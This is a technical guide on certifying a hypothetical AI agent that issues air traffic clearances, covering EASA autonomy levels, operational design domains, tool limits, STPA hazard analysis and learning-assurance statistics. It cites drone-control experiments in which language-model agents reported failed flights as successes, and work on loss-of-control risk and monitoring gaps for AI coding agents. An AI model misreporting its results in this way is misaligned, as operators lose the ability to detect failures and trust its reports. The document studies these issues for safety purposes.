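The version that suggests clearances is Level 1B only if the controller sends them. Issue 02 is inconsistent about designs in which the controller presses "accept" and the agent transmits the message. One note allows automatic action at Level 1, but the description of Level 2A includes systems that automatically carry out a person's decision. Under the rule for doubtful cases, such a design is Level 2A.

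The supervised version is Level 2B because it sends routine clearances without asking, and so holds some authority. The controller can intervene, but Level 2A leaves full authority with the controller, who must be able to cross-check every decision. That is realistic at ten clearances an hour but doubtful at two a minute. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* describes a similar research system, a digital air traffic controller that works as a member of the control team.

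Overriding a clearance is harder than cancelling a computer command, because once a pilot has started to follow the clearance, the controller can only issue another. If two aircraft are flying head-on, each at 480 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles a minute. If a controller takes 30 seconds to notice and correct a mistake, the aircraft will be 8 nautical miles closer.

The version that acts alone is Level 3A because a remote supervisor can still take over. Without that supervisor, it would be Level 3B. According to mefby, EASA's proposed Issue 03 also describes "delegated oversight" for Level 3, in which an independent system does the monitoring instead of a human.

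### How the level changes the evidence

The objectives in Issue 02 are cumulative. Some apply to every level it covers, some from Level 1B upward, some from 2A upward, and some only to 2B. At Level 2B, the sector agent would have to share its picture of the traffic and exchange tasks with the controller during the work, and the applicant would need evidence that both are effective. Issue 02 has no objectives for Level 3, though EASA expects that level to need more.

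The AI level also affects how much the rules have to change. For aircraft equipment, EASA expected the existing framework to be adequate up to Level 2A and thought Level 2B would need new guidance. For air traffic systems, it thought the regulations allowed all of Levels 1 and 2.

EASA treats AI level and assurance level as largely independent, because even a Level 1A display, which decides nothing, can be very dangerous if it hides a conflict. EASA's initial cap on criticality, set out in Issue 02, excludes learned components at DAL A or B, or at SWAL 1 or 2, and allows unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at DAL D or SWAL 4. If the hazard assessment put the sector agent's network at SWAL 2, the cap would exclude it even if the applicant called it an adviser. The applicant would have to change the design so that a wrong suggestion did less harm.

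Issue 02 also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside the learned component. Mefby reports that Issue 03 would allow a one-level reduction, within limits, for AI shown to make operations safer overall.

Applicants have good reason to understate the agent's authority, because a lower level requires less evidence and approvals at Level 2 may be years away. The easiest way to understate it is to keep a human approval step in the procedure but leave the controller no time to think. If controllers accept nearly every suggestion within two seconds, the agent is in practice making the decisions. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that controllers have stopped checking, because the suggestions may be good. A simulator test that inserts some wrong suggestions and counts how many the controllers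 catch would be more informative.

### Writing the operational domain and the ODD

mefby reports that EASA regards the OD and ODD as a "proxy" for the traceability that neural networks lack. The applicant shows instead that an output came from within the declared conditions. This is a weaker guarantee, since the network can still be wrong inside its domain.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters depend on one another. *Towards an Operational Design Domain for Safe Human-AI Teaming* (Stefani, Jameel et al., 2024) works towards an ODD for AI-based air traffic control. A short version for the sector agent might look like this, with illustrative values.

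| Condition | Whole system (OD) | Learned component (ODD) | How the system knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft in the sector | 0–18 | 0–14, but at most 8 if storms cover more than 10% of the sector | Radar tracks |
| Altitude | 29,000–41,000 ft | 28,000–42,000 ft | Altitude reports from aircraft |
| Storm cover | 0–30% | 0–20% | Weather radar, up to 5 minutes old |
| Wind | Up to 180 knots | Up to 150 knots | Forecasts and aircraft reports |
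| Time between radar updates | Up to 12 seconds | Up to 8 seconds | Time stamps |
| Communication | Datalink or voice | Datalink only | Datalink connection status |
| Aircraft in an emergency | Included | Excluded | Emergency transponder code or datalink message |

The traffic limit in the first row falls when storms leave less room to manoeuvre. In most rows the ODD is narrower than the OD, and the controller or conventional software has to cover the difference. With 16 aircraft in the sector, for example, the controller takes over from the network. The version that acts alone has no controller at the position, so the applicant must either shrink the OD to fit the ODD or provide a backup that can run the sector. As an exception, EASA lets an ODD range extend beyond the OD if that improves the model's performance. The altitude range is wider for this reason, so that the network also trains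 on traffic just outside the sector.

Experts usually write such a table early in development, drawing on standards and their own knowledge. Christensen and colleagues argue that the result is often incomplete. Many ranges are evident, but dependencies that involve something like weather are almost impossible to define in advance. Their alternative derives the ODD from recorded data. Each record becomes a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, surrounded by a smooth hump that scores 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. The method combines the scores of all the humps at a new condition x:

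α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded conditions give x scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give it 0, the total is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. x is inside the ODD if its total reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold using separate records, to limit how often valid conditions are wrongly excluded. If the data include conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby humps until those conditions score well below the threshold.

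A table of ranges alone would allow the heaviest traffic and the worst storms at the same time, even if no controller had ever worked in both together. The data-driven method excludes such combinations. But it removes near-duplicate records before it draws the boundary, so one unusual afternoon can extend the domain as far as a thousand similar afternoons would. The records may also show only that human controllers coped, perhaps by doing something the agent can't do, so experts still have to decide which records belong in the domain. The method works on continuous parameters, so a table row such as "datalink only" needs separate treatment.

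A domain can easily become too wide to test. To check whether a dataset is complete, EASA suggests dividing the space of conditions into cells and counting the data points in each. Cutting each of the table's five numerical parameters into ten slices gives 100,000 cells, and simulating one minute of traffic in each would take about 69 days on one machine. Five more parameters, such as crossing angle and message delay, would raise the total to ten billion cells and the time to about 19,000 years, or 19 years on a thousand machines. Even then, one minute per cell would prove little. Dependencies between parameters can reduce the number of cells. For example, ruling out heavy traffic in storms removes every cell that combines them. Otherwise, the applicant has to narrow the ranges or justify coarser slices.

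The last column of the table shows whether the system can detect that it has left its domain. A pilot with smoke in the cockpit will probably report it by voice, and an agent that receives only datalink messages will continue to treat the flight as normal. The applicant could add speech recognition, have a controller listen and take over the aircraft, or show that the agent is safe even when it doesn't detect the emergency. Unusual combinations of conditions are harder to detect, because every reading can be in range while the overall pattern is unlike anything in training. EASA's objectives therefore cover monitoring the distribution of inputs as well as their ranges. The monitor can be designed later, but the ODD is defective if it includes a condition that nothing can measure.

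### Limits on actions, tools, memory and permissions

An operational design domain (ODD) can't set ranges for free text, and similarity to familiar messages is a poor substitute, since "able to climb now" and "unable to climb now" have opposite meanings but differ by only two letters. The applicant can narrow the problem by letting the language model handle only certain message types and sending everything else to the controller.

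An ODD also describes the conditions around the agent but does not limit its actions. In perfect weather with three aircraft in the sector, the agent could still send a clearance to the wrong one. The closest idea to a limit on actions in Issue 02 is the *allocation scheme*, the fixed set of tasks that the system may ever receive. In EASA's example, a system that manages altitude can use the flaps, thrust and autopilot but has no access to other aircraft functions. The tasks assigned to the system at a particular moment are its *allocation pattern*. At Level 2A the designers define these patterns in advance, while at Level 2B the patterns can change during operation, but only within the scheme.

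An applicant with a tool-using agent has to extend this idea to software. For the sector agent, illustrative limits might be:

- It may issue altitude, heading and speed clearances and transfer aircraft to the next frequency, but only for aircraft in its own sector, and with no turn over 30 degrees.
- It may call the path predictor, the conflict checker and the datalink. The datalink accepts a clearance only if the conflict checker has passed that exact message.
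- It may keep notes on a flight until the flight leaves the sector, when other software deletes them. Its behaviour then can't drift from one shift to the next through what it has stored.
- It has no permission to change flight plans, separation limits or its own settings, and the controller can cut off its datalink access with one action.

Conventional software outside the model should enforce these limits. If developers write them only into the language model's instructions, the model may misread them. Engineers can trace and test a 30-degree limit written in ordinary code as they would any other software requirement.

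EASA also expects an applicant who uses an off-the-shelf model to analyse its unneeded functions and prepare to deactivate them. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose language model can do, so the applicant can't switch off the unwanted abilities one by one. The practical substitute is to remove the tools and permissions that would let the model act on those abilities, though EASA may not accept this as deactivation.

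Strict limits can create hazards of their own. Two aircraft that come into conflict late may need a 60-degree turn, which the sector agent cannot order. The applicant should test the limits against every scenario in the ConOps. If the agent cannot resolve a scenario within the limits, the applicant has to either loosen the limit or assign the case to the controller and check that the controller has time to handle it.

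## Finding hazards, including feedback loops between system layers

After defining the agent's function and limits, the applicant has to find out how the agent could contribute to an accident. Aviation's standard methods start from functions that fail, but an agent can send two aircraft towards each other while every part of it works as designed. The applicant therefore also needs to look for unsafe interactions, including those that build up over months through training data, staff skills or company policy.

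### Functional hazard assessment and fault trees

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment (FHA), which rates the loss or malfunction of each function on the severity scale. The FAA tells applicants to start early, update the assessment as the design changes, and consider functions in combination, because losing two at once can be worse than losing either one alone.

The sector agent's function "choose the next clearance" has at least three failure conditions. The agent may stop and alert the controller, whose workload then jumps. It may stop without an alert, leaving the controller waiting for clearances that never come. Or it may send a clearance that puts two aircraft in conflict. The severity of each depends on how quickly the controller notices. In aircraft certification, the FAA expects applicants who rely on the crew's response to also examine what happens if the crew responds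 late or not at all.

A fault tree starts from one failure condition and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. When several independent events must all happen, engineers multiply their probabilities. One combination in an FAA example pairs a hidden failure, which can go undiscovered for 1,000 hours and has a probability of 4 × 10⁻³, with an active failure, which has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ during a 2.5-hour flight. The FAA's criteria reject this pair, even though the product is only 10⁻⁹, because the hidden failure's probability is greater than 1 in 1,000.

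Multiplying the probabilities in a fault tree is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose the sector agent's network picks a conflicting clearance one time in 1,000, the conflict checker misses one conflict in 10,000, and the controller misses one in ten. The fault tree gives a probability of 10⁻⁸ per clearance that all three fail. But all three use the same radar tracks. If an error in the tracks hides a conflict from them once in 100,000 clearances, the real probability is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher.

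### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX accidents involved a dependence of this kind, between a sensor and the pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* covers the Lion Air crash in the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and the Ethiopian Airlines crash at Ejere on 10 March 2019. Everyone aboard both aircraft died. Both aircraft had a flight control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

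The NTSB found that the pilots did not respond to MCAS as the functional hazard assessments had assumed. The control law relied on a sensor reading, and if that reading was wrong, safety depended on the pilots recognising and countering the unwanted movement. But NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt pointed out, in a statement carried by the Flight Safety Foundation, that the pilots were dealing with several alarms at once. A fault tree with separate branches for "sensor wrong" and "pilots respond too late" would have understated the risk, because a bad sensor reading can also set off the alarms that slow the pilots down.

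The NTSB also criticised the FAA's guidance for allowing manufacturers to make such assumptions about pilots without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts. The same problem could arise with the sector agent. If its radar feed freezes, the agent may send bad clearances just as the controller's screen fills with warnings. An applicant who assumes the controller will stop a bad clearance within ten seconds should test that assumption with those warnings displayed.

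### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of MIT divide the analysis into four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that causes a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
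3. For each command, find the situations in which it would be unsafe. These are *unsafe control actions*.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen, and why a safe command might not be carried out.

Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashes while landing. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, the touchdown sensor registers the vibration, and the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air. The legs, sensor and computer all worked as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can also occur in AI systems even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

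STPA considers the worst case. An analyst keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work when needed. The method gives no probabilities, so it does not replace the fault tree.

### A short STPA of the sector agent

The version analysed here sends routine clearances while a controller supervises. The loss is death in a mid-air collision. The hazard, one of the handbook's examples, is that aircraft violate minimum separation. STPA uses "controller" for anything that gives commands, but here it always means the human air traffic controller.

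| Who or what acts | On what | Commands | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | Sector agent | Stop a clearance, take over an aircraft, cut off the datalink | Display of clearances, alerts |
| Controller | Flight crew | Spoken clearances | Spoken replies, radar |
| Sector agent | Flight crew | Datalink clearances | Datalink replies, radar |
| Collision-avoidance equipment | Flight crew | "Climb" or "descend" | Signals from nearby aircraft |
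| Flight crew | Aircraft | Flight controls, autopilot settings | Instruments |

Three of the rows end at the flight crew, who can therefore receive three different instructions. The handbook warns that controllers working in parallel on one process may make wrong assumptions about what the others are doing. The table also lacks any feedback from the voice radio to the agent.

Commands can be unsafe in four ways, which Thomas describes in the handbook as provably complete.

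| Way of being unsafe | Example for the sector agent |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | Two aircraft converge at the same level and the agent sends nothing |
| Given | The agent clears an aircraft to a level that the controller has just given another aircraft by voice |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends a turn after the aircraft are too close for it to help |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent leaves an aircraft on an avoiding heading until it enters the next sector |

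Language models are known to make timing errors. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) tested models that flew simulated drones by calling software tools. When asked to hold for about ten seconds, the models came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials, and in 53 they ended the hold before eight seconds. A model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another tool call.

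Take, for example, the hazard in the second row of the table. Aircraft B is at 37,000 feet, and the controller tells its crew by voice to descend to 35,000. The agent's records still show B staying at 37,000, so the agent picks 35,000 feet for aircraft A, which is due to climb from 33,000 on a crossing path. The conflict checker uses the same records, so it passes the clearance. A and B are now both cleared to the same level. Radar will show B's descent only after an update or two, and by then A's crew may have started to climb.

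No part failed. The agent and the conflict checker lacked the same piece of information, so the checker gave no protection. The controller may have assumed that the agent had received the spoken instruction.

Accurate feedback can also mislead. Ramos Silva and Burke's models reported 62 failed flights as successes. In 23 of these, the drone software had sent a true message that was easy to misread, usually "success" for a movement command that the drone had accepted but not yet carried out. The sector agent might similarly misread "message delivered" as confirmation that a crew is climbing.

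The analyst turns the unsafe action into a safety constraint: the agent must not send a clearance that conflicts with any instruction a crew has already received, by datalink or by voice. This requires a design change. The controller could type in every spoken instruction, but controllers won't do that in an emergency. Speech recognition might capture them most of the time. Pressing the radio's transmit key could also block the agent's clearances until the controller confirms what has changed. But the block would also stop the agent from separating two other aircraft that are converging, which is the unsafe action in the first row of the table. The engineers have to repeat the analysis on the new design.

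*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn such constraints into rules on tool calls. Software outside the agent forbids some sequences of calls, requires others, allows others, and refers the rest to a person. The researchers modelled a calendar agent with three tools and had a program search every sequence up to a set length. The program soon found a way for private information to leak into an email, but found none after the rules were added. A rule for the sector agent might forbid any datalink clearance if the controller has spoken on the radio since the agent's records were last updated. The guarantee covers only the hazards that someone has identified and written as rules.

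### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew received conflicting instructions. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, records 71 deaths. The aircraft had approached each other at right angles at the same level. Both carried TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells crews to climb or descend, independently of air traffic control.

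The BFU identified two immediate causes, according to Aviation Safety Network. First, air traffic control in Zurich did not notice the conflict in time, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend when it could no longer ensure separation. Second, the Tupolev's crew kept descending after their TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The 757's crew were also descending, following their own TCAS, and reported this to Zurich 13 seconds before the collision.

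A controller in Karlsruhe had already received an automatic conflict alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get a connection. The procedures for responding to TCAS were also unclear. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently.

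The sector agent would add a third source of instructions, so one constraint is that it must send nothing to an aircraft whose crew are following TCAS. The 757's crew reported their TCAS descent by voice, which the sector agent doesn't receive. The same missing feedback as in the earlier example could therefore lead the agent to break this constraint.

### Layers from model to regulator

Hazards can also come from the layers around the agent. The table runs from the regulator at the top down to the model.

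| Layer | For the sector agent | What it controls | Feedback it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Aviation authority | Rules and approvals | Incident reports, audits |
| Organisation | Air traffic service provider | Staffing, procedures, agent versions and limits | Incident reports, counts of overrides |
| Human operator | Controller | The agent, and crews by voice | Display, alerts, spoken replies |
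| Equipment | Radar, datalink | Which data and messages get through | Receipts, radar returns |
| Agent software | Path predictor, tool calls | Clearances sent | Tool results, radar tracks |
| Model | Neural network, language model | The next proposed action | Current inputs, and service data at retraining |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses the layers around AI coding agents used inside AI companies. It models a generic company from public documents, so its findings concern published arrangements, not any one firm's practice. The documents describe the lower layers fairly well, including access controls, monitoring and code review, but describe the higher layers in much less detail. For example, they name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. The paper also questions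 a 30-minute delay in monitoring. At two clearances a minute, the sector agent would send 60 in that time.

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the inputs, data or human behaviour that the system later depends on. Four loops matter here, and all four can occur without a component failing.

### Removed parts and training data

Suppose a maintenance agent monitors 1,000 identical parts, of which 50 would fail before the next overhaul. It removes 100 parts because they vibrate more than the rest. Forty would have failed and 60 are healthy. Of the 900 parts left on the aircraft, 10 fail, so the agent has prevented 80% of the failures.

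The airline then retrains the model on its service records. What the model learns depends on how the records treat the removed parts.

| Data used for retraining | Failures | Parts | Apparent failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records from before the agent | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Only the parts left in service | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| All parts, with removed ones marked "did not fail" | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
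| All parts, with shop findings for removed ones | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

If the airline drops the removed parts from the data, the remaining data have a failure rate of 1.1% and no examples of high vibration, so the model can't learn that vibration is a warning sign. Marking the removed parts "did not fail" is worse. The data then contain no failures among 100 parts with high vibration and 10 among 900 with low vibration, so high vibration looks like a sign of health. The retrained agent leaves parts with high vibration on the aircraft, and all 50 failures happen in the next batch. The next version learns from those failures to remove such parts again, and the airline alternates between a good agent and a useless one.

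Keeping the old data slows this feedback loop but doesn't stop it. In the records from before the agent, 40 of 100 high-vibration parts failed. Adding a batch of 100 removals wrongly marked as non-failures lowers the failure rate to 20%, and a second batch lowers it to 13%. If the agent removes parts whose estimated risk is above 15%, it then stops removing these parts.

Shop inspection corrects the error. Mechanics take the 100 removed parts apart and find that 40 were about to fail and 60 had nothing wrong. Adding the 10 that failed in service gives 50 parts in 1,000, or 5%, that had failed or were about to, and the link with vibration reappears.

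Inspections can be wrong because mechanics have to judge from wear whether a part would have failed. Suppose mechanics miss 10 of the 40 bad parts and condemn 6 of the 60 healthy ones. The total comes to 46 failures, or 4.6%, which looks close to the true rate even though 16 parts are mislabeled. The airline should therefore check individual findings as well as the overall rate. It also helps if the mechanics don't know what the agent predicted.

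EASA's proposed ban on learning in service does not break this loop, because developers can retrain offline on the same distorted records. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) proposes using operational data to re-evaluate and improve a learned component with each iteration. This makes sense only if the data include what the agent's own actions have hidden. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes DeepSTPA, a version of STPA that adds the development of the learned component to the control structure, so analysts can treat "collect training data" as a command that may be unsafe. DeepSTPA finds more hazards than ordinary STPA, but the analysis is longer and more complicated.

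### Advice, skill and attention

Suppose a controller used to resolve 40 conflicts a shift and the sector agent now resolves 38 of them. The controller still has to resolve the two hardest, which the agent could not handle, but with less practice than before. Like most people working with a system that is usually right, the controller may also check the agent's work less carefully.

The organisation can make this worse. If overrides fall from ten a month to four, the agent may be making fewer mistakes, or controllers may be missing six a month that they used to catch. Managers who assume the agent has improved may give it more traffic or cut staff, which leaves controllers even less time to check its work. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar pattern with coding agents, where ordinary variation in daily work can gradually wear down safeguards without any single failure.

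Doshi and colleagues warn that adding too many confirmation prompts leads people to approve out of habit. Regular shifts without the agent would preserve controllers' skill, and repeating the simulator test with wrong suggestions would show whether controllers still check them.

### Agents that react to each other

Suppose a storm closes an airport and ten airlines each have an agent that chooses diversions. The nearest alternative has six free parking stands. All ten agents see them and choose that airport. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but four crews arrive to find no space and have less fuel left to divert again.

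Agents can also amplify each other's corrections. Suppose the agent in one sector delays traffic by 60 seconds, the agent in the next sector responds with a change 1.2 times as large, and the two keep responding to each other in the same proportion. After ten responses, the change has grown to more than six minutes. If each response were only 0.8 times as large, the change would shrink to about six seconds. An engineer who tests one agent beside a simulated agent that never reacts will see neither result. The applicant therefore has to analyse the agents together and set a rule for which one yields, and someone has to repeat this work whenever an adjacent sector installs a new version.

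### Incident reports that change rules and designs

Incident reports are supposed to correct the other three loops. The 737 MAX accidents show that this can work but can take years. After the second crash in March 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. A 2020 law required the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them. The FAA added this to its guidance in August 2024, almost five and a half years after the crash. A developer who updates an agent every three months would release more than 20 versions in that time.

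Incidents also have to reach the people who can act on them. Ramos Silva and Burke's models reported half of the 124 failed flights to the operator as successes. An organisation that relied on such an agent's reports would miss half of the failures, and its records would make the agent look much safer than it is. Incident data should come from radar tracks, flight recorders and shop findings instead. Somebody also needs the authority to restrict the agent at once, without waiting for a rule change.

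### Evidence for STPA and the dependence on the analyst

Most of the aviation evidence for STPA comes from an FAA-sponsored project. Experts from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the UN's aviation agency applied STPA to real systems that had already been through the standard process. They then compared their findings with problems that had appeared in service, which they had not known about during the analysis. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that the experts found real flaws that other teams had overlooked.

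That is a good but small test. It involved about 20 FAA experts plus those from the other agencies, relied heavily on surveys, and did not cover a full certification project. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Most participants believed STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current methods, but they already knew how the aircraft had crashed.

Other comparisons are mixed. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* recounts how MIT researchers repeated the wheel-brake example from ARP4761, the standard for safety assessment, and found hazards that the original had omitted. In the same email discussion, Ladkin (2014) agreed that traditional methods need improving but was wary of generalising from this result. On a car's collision-avoidance system, STPA and a traditional analysis of failure modes produced similar results.

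A common objection to STPA is that its results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept this about their own work and present their results as "one defensible application of each method". Different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. For example, an analyst who left voice radio out of the sector agent's control structure would have missed the conflict between aircraft A and B.

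The objection is right, but it also applies to an FHA, which the FAA says requires experienced engineering judgment. More structure helps. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) provides fixed steps for drawing the control structure and a minimum set of unsafe actions to consider, though it does not test whether separate analysts who use them agree. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal way to write the causes, partly so reviewers can spot gaps.

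An applicant could also estimate how many hazardous scenarios remain unfound by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 24 are the same. The second team found 60% of the first team's scenarios. If it also found about 60% of all scenarios, the total is about 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the same obscure hazards.

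Some analysts now use language models to help find hazards, but these tools can introduce hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The hazards include unlogged model calls, tampered system descriptions that distort the analysis, and reports emailed with unresolved validation errors. An applicant who uses such a tool should record the model version and inputs, and have engineers check the control structure themselves.

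The FAA does not yet have guidance for applicants who want to base a submission on STPA, or criteria specific enough for its staff to review one. For now, an applicant would be wise to use the FHA and fault trees to show compliance, and STPA to find requirements that those methods miss.

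## Producing evidence for the learned component

Hazard analysis produces constraints on what the agent may do, but engineers can't turn these into detailed requirements for a neural network's weights. EASA therefore asks for *learning assurance*, which is planned evidence that the data, training and testing of a learned component justify confidence in its behaviour on unseen inputs.

EASA's method works best for supervised learning from labelled examples. The sector agent's main network learned by reinforcement, so a simpler component makes a better first example. Suppose the developers add a *climb network* to the agent's path predictor. This network learns from radar records of past climbs to predict how fast an aircraft will climb.

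### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing the code, the equipment and finally the whole system. For a learned component, EASA joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, engineers go from requirements to data and training, then verify the trained model. In the second, they put the model on the computer that will run it in service and verify it again there. The rest of the system follows the ordinary V in parallel.

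| Stage | What the applicant does | Main documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Explains how it will meet each objective | Plan for learning assurance |
| Requirements | Defines the ODD and the quality the data must have | Validated requirements for model and data |
| Data management | Collects, labels, cleans and divides the data | Three datasets, with records tracing them to their sources |
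| Training | Chooses a type of model and fits it to the data | Model architecture, training curves, validation results |
| Verification of the trained model | Measures accuracy, stability and robustness on independent data | Test report, final model description |
| Implementation | Converts the model for the target computer | Record of each conversion and its effect; ordinary software and hardware evidence |
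| Verification on the target computer | Repeats the tests there | Second test report, explaining any differences |
| Final check | Confirms that data and tests covered the ODD | Coverage analysis |

Data requirements fill much of the role that detailed software requirements fill in conventional software. They cover properties such as accuracy, origin, labelling and independence. For the climb network, the data might have to include at least 500 climbs by each aircraft type, some of them on hot days, when engines produce less thrust.

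The labels come from radar records and can be wrong. If a controller told an aircraft to level off halfway, the record shows a slow climb by an aircraft that could have climbed quickly. Cleaning the data can also introduce errors. Developers might delete every climb above 6,000 feet per minute as a radar fault, when some are real climbs by lightly loaded business jets. If such a choice creates a new requirement, EASA expects the applicant to report it to the engineers who do the safety assessment.

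Developers then divide the data. They fit the weights on the *training set*, compare candidate models on the *validation set*, and measure the chosen model on the *test set*. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two. That rule is too weak for radar data. If developers assign individual radar updates to the sets at random, the test set will contain updates recorded seconds away from ones in the training set, and the network will look better than it is. They should keep all the data from each flight, or preferably each day, in the same set.

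The data should be complete, covering every part of the ODD, and representative, with conditions in the proportions that occur in service. These aims conflict. If 1% of flights take place on hot days, developers may have to raise that share to 10% in the training set before the network learns those conditions.

Measuring either property is hard. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports on a two-year project, ending in 2024, that EASA commissioned to find practical methods for the hardest parts of the W-shaped process. The project tested methods on three uses: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in images of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but no method they tested could isolate any of them. Results remained "fuzzy" and needed expert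 analysis, and the experiments on speech data produced nothing useful. An applicant therefore can't rely on a completeness score alone and has to explain why experts consider the data sufficient.

During training, the applicant records how the error falls and shows that the process is reproducible. Small changes to the training data or the random starting weights should have little effect on how the trained model behaves.

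Implementation can change the model again, for example when developers round its weights from 32 bits to 8 to save memory. If rounding alters the model's behaviour, EASA requires the applicant to return to the training stage and verify the altered version. Existing standards cover most of the remaining software and hardware work, but EASA acknowledged in 2024 that graphics processors, which run much of today's AI, would need their own guidance.

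For the final check, EASA expects tests to cover every pair of ODD parameters. Five parameters divided into ten ranges each give 1,000 pairwise combinations, compared with 100,000 combinations of all five. Pairwise testing is practical, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a heavy aircraft, a hot day and a strong wind.

### How far a test result can be trusted

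Suppose the climb network is wrong on 1% of its test cases, where "wrong" means missing the actual rate by more than 500 feet per minute. Its true error rate in service could be higher or lower. If the n test cases are independent and come from the same conditions as service, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between the measured and true error rates is no more than:

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

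This is Hoeffding's inequality, with δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 100,000 cases, the gap is √(3.69 / 200,000), or about 0.43 percentage points, so if the observed error rate is 1%, the true rate is between 0.57% and 1.43%.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, whereas bounds calculated from the training data usually do, and they are much looser. EASA describes one that uses the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern a model can fit. With a VC dimension of 10,000 and 100,000 training examples, it allows a gap of about 55 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take more than a billion examples. Galibert and colleagues obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but their results for deep networks were inconclusive. EASA therefore lets applicants use bounds from the testing phase, which require a large extra dataset.

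Even a gap of 0.43 points is far too wide for aviation's targets. Suppose the climb network makes 120 predictions an hour and any wrong one would cause a major failure condition. To meet the large-aircraft limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, its error rate would have to stay below about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per prediction. Resolving a gap that small with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 270 trillion test cases. A network that makes no errors in testing needs fewer, because zero errors in n cases support an error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, but it would still need about 36 million independent cases. A network with a 1% error rate falls far short of the limit, so the applicant has to design the system to ensure that a wrong prediction almost never does harm.

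The calculation is also easy to misuse. Errors within one flight tend to be correlated, so 100,000 radar updates from 100 flights may provide little more evidence than 100 independent cases, which gives a gap of about 14 points. Reusing the test set also weakens the result. If developers compare 100 models that they fixed in advance, the gap grows from 0.43 to 0.64 points. If they use the test results to design the next model, no simple correction works, and EASA warns that they may need a new test set.

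The bound fails when conditions in service differ from those in the test data. Suppose the climb network is wrong on 20% of hot-day climbs and 0.6% of others. If hot-day climbs make up 2% of the test set, the measured error rate is 1%. In a heatwave, when they make up 30% of climbs, the rate rises to 6.4%. An agent's own actions can also cause such a change. If the sector agent arranges traffic in patterns that human controllers never use, even years of recorded traffic won't represent the conditions it creates.

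Applicants also have to decide what counts as an error. In the speech-recognition part of MLEAP, the target was at most 10% of words wrong. At that rate, if errors fell independently, a ten-word instruction would contain at least one wrong word 65% of the time. A wrong altitude is dangerous, but it adds no more to the error rate than a harmless wrong greeting. Galibert and colleagues similarly ask what a 95% accuracy figure means unless the developers examine the other 5%. For a damage detector, those errors might all be missed lightning strikes.

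### Robustness and explanations

EASA distinguishes *stability* under ordinary disturbances, such as radar noise, from *robustness* under adverse conditions. Robustness tests include rare cases at the edges of the ODD, inputs outside it, and *adversarial* inputs, which are designed to make the model fail.

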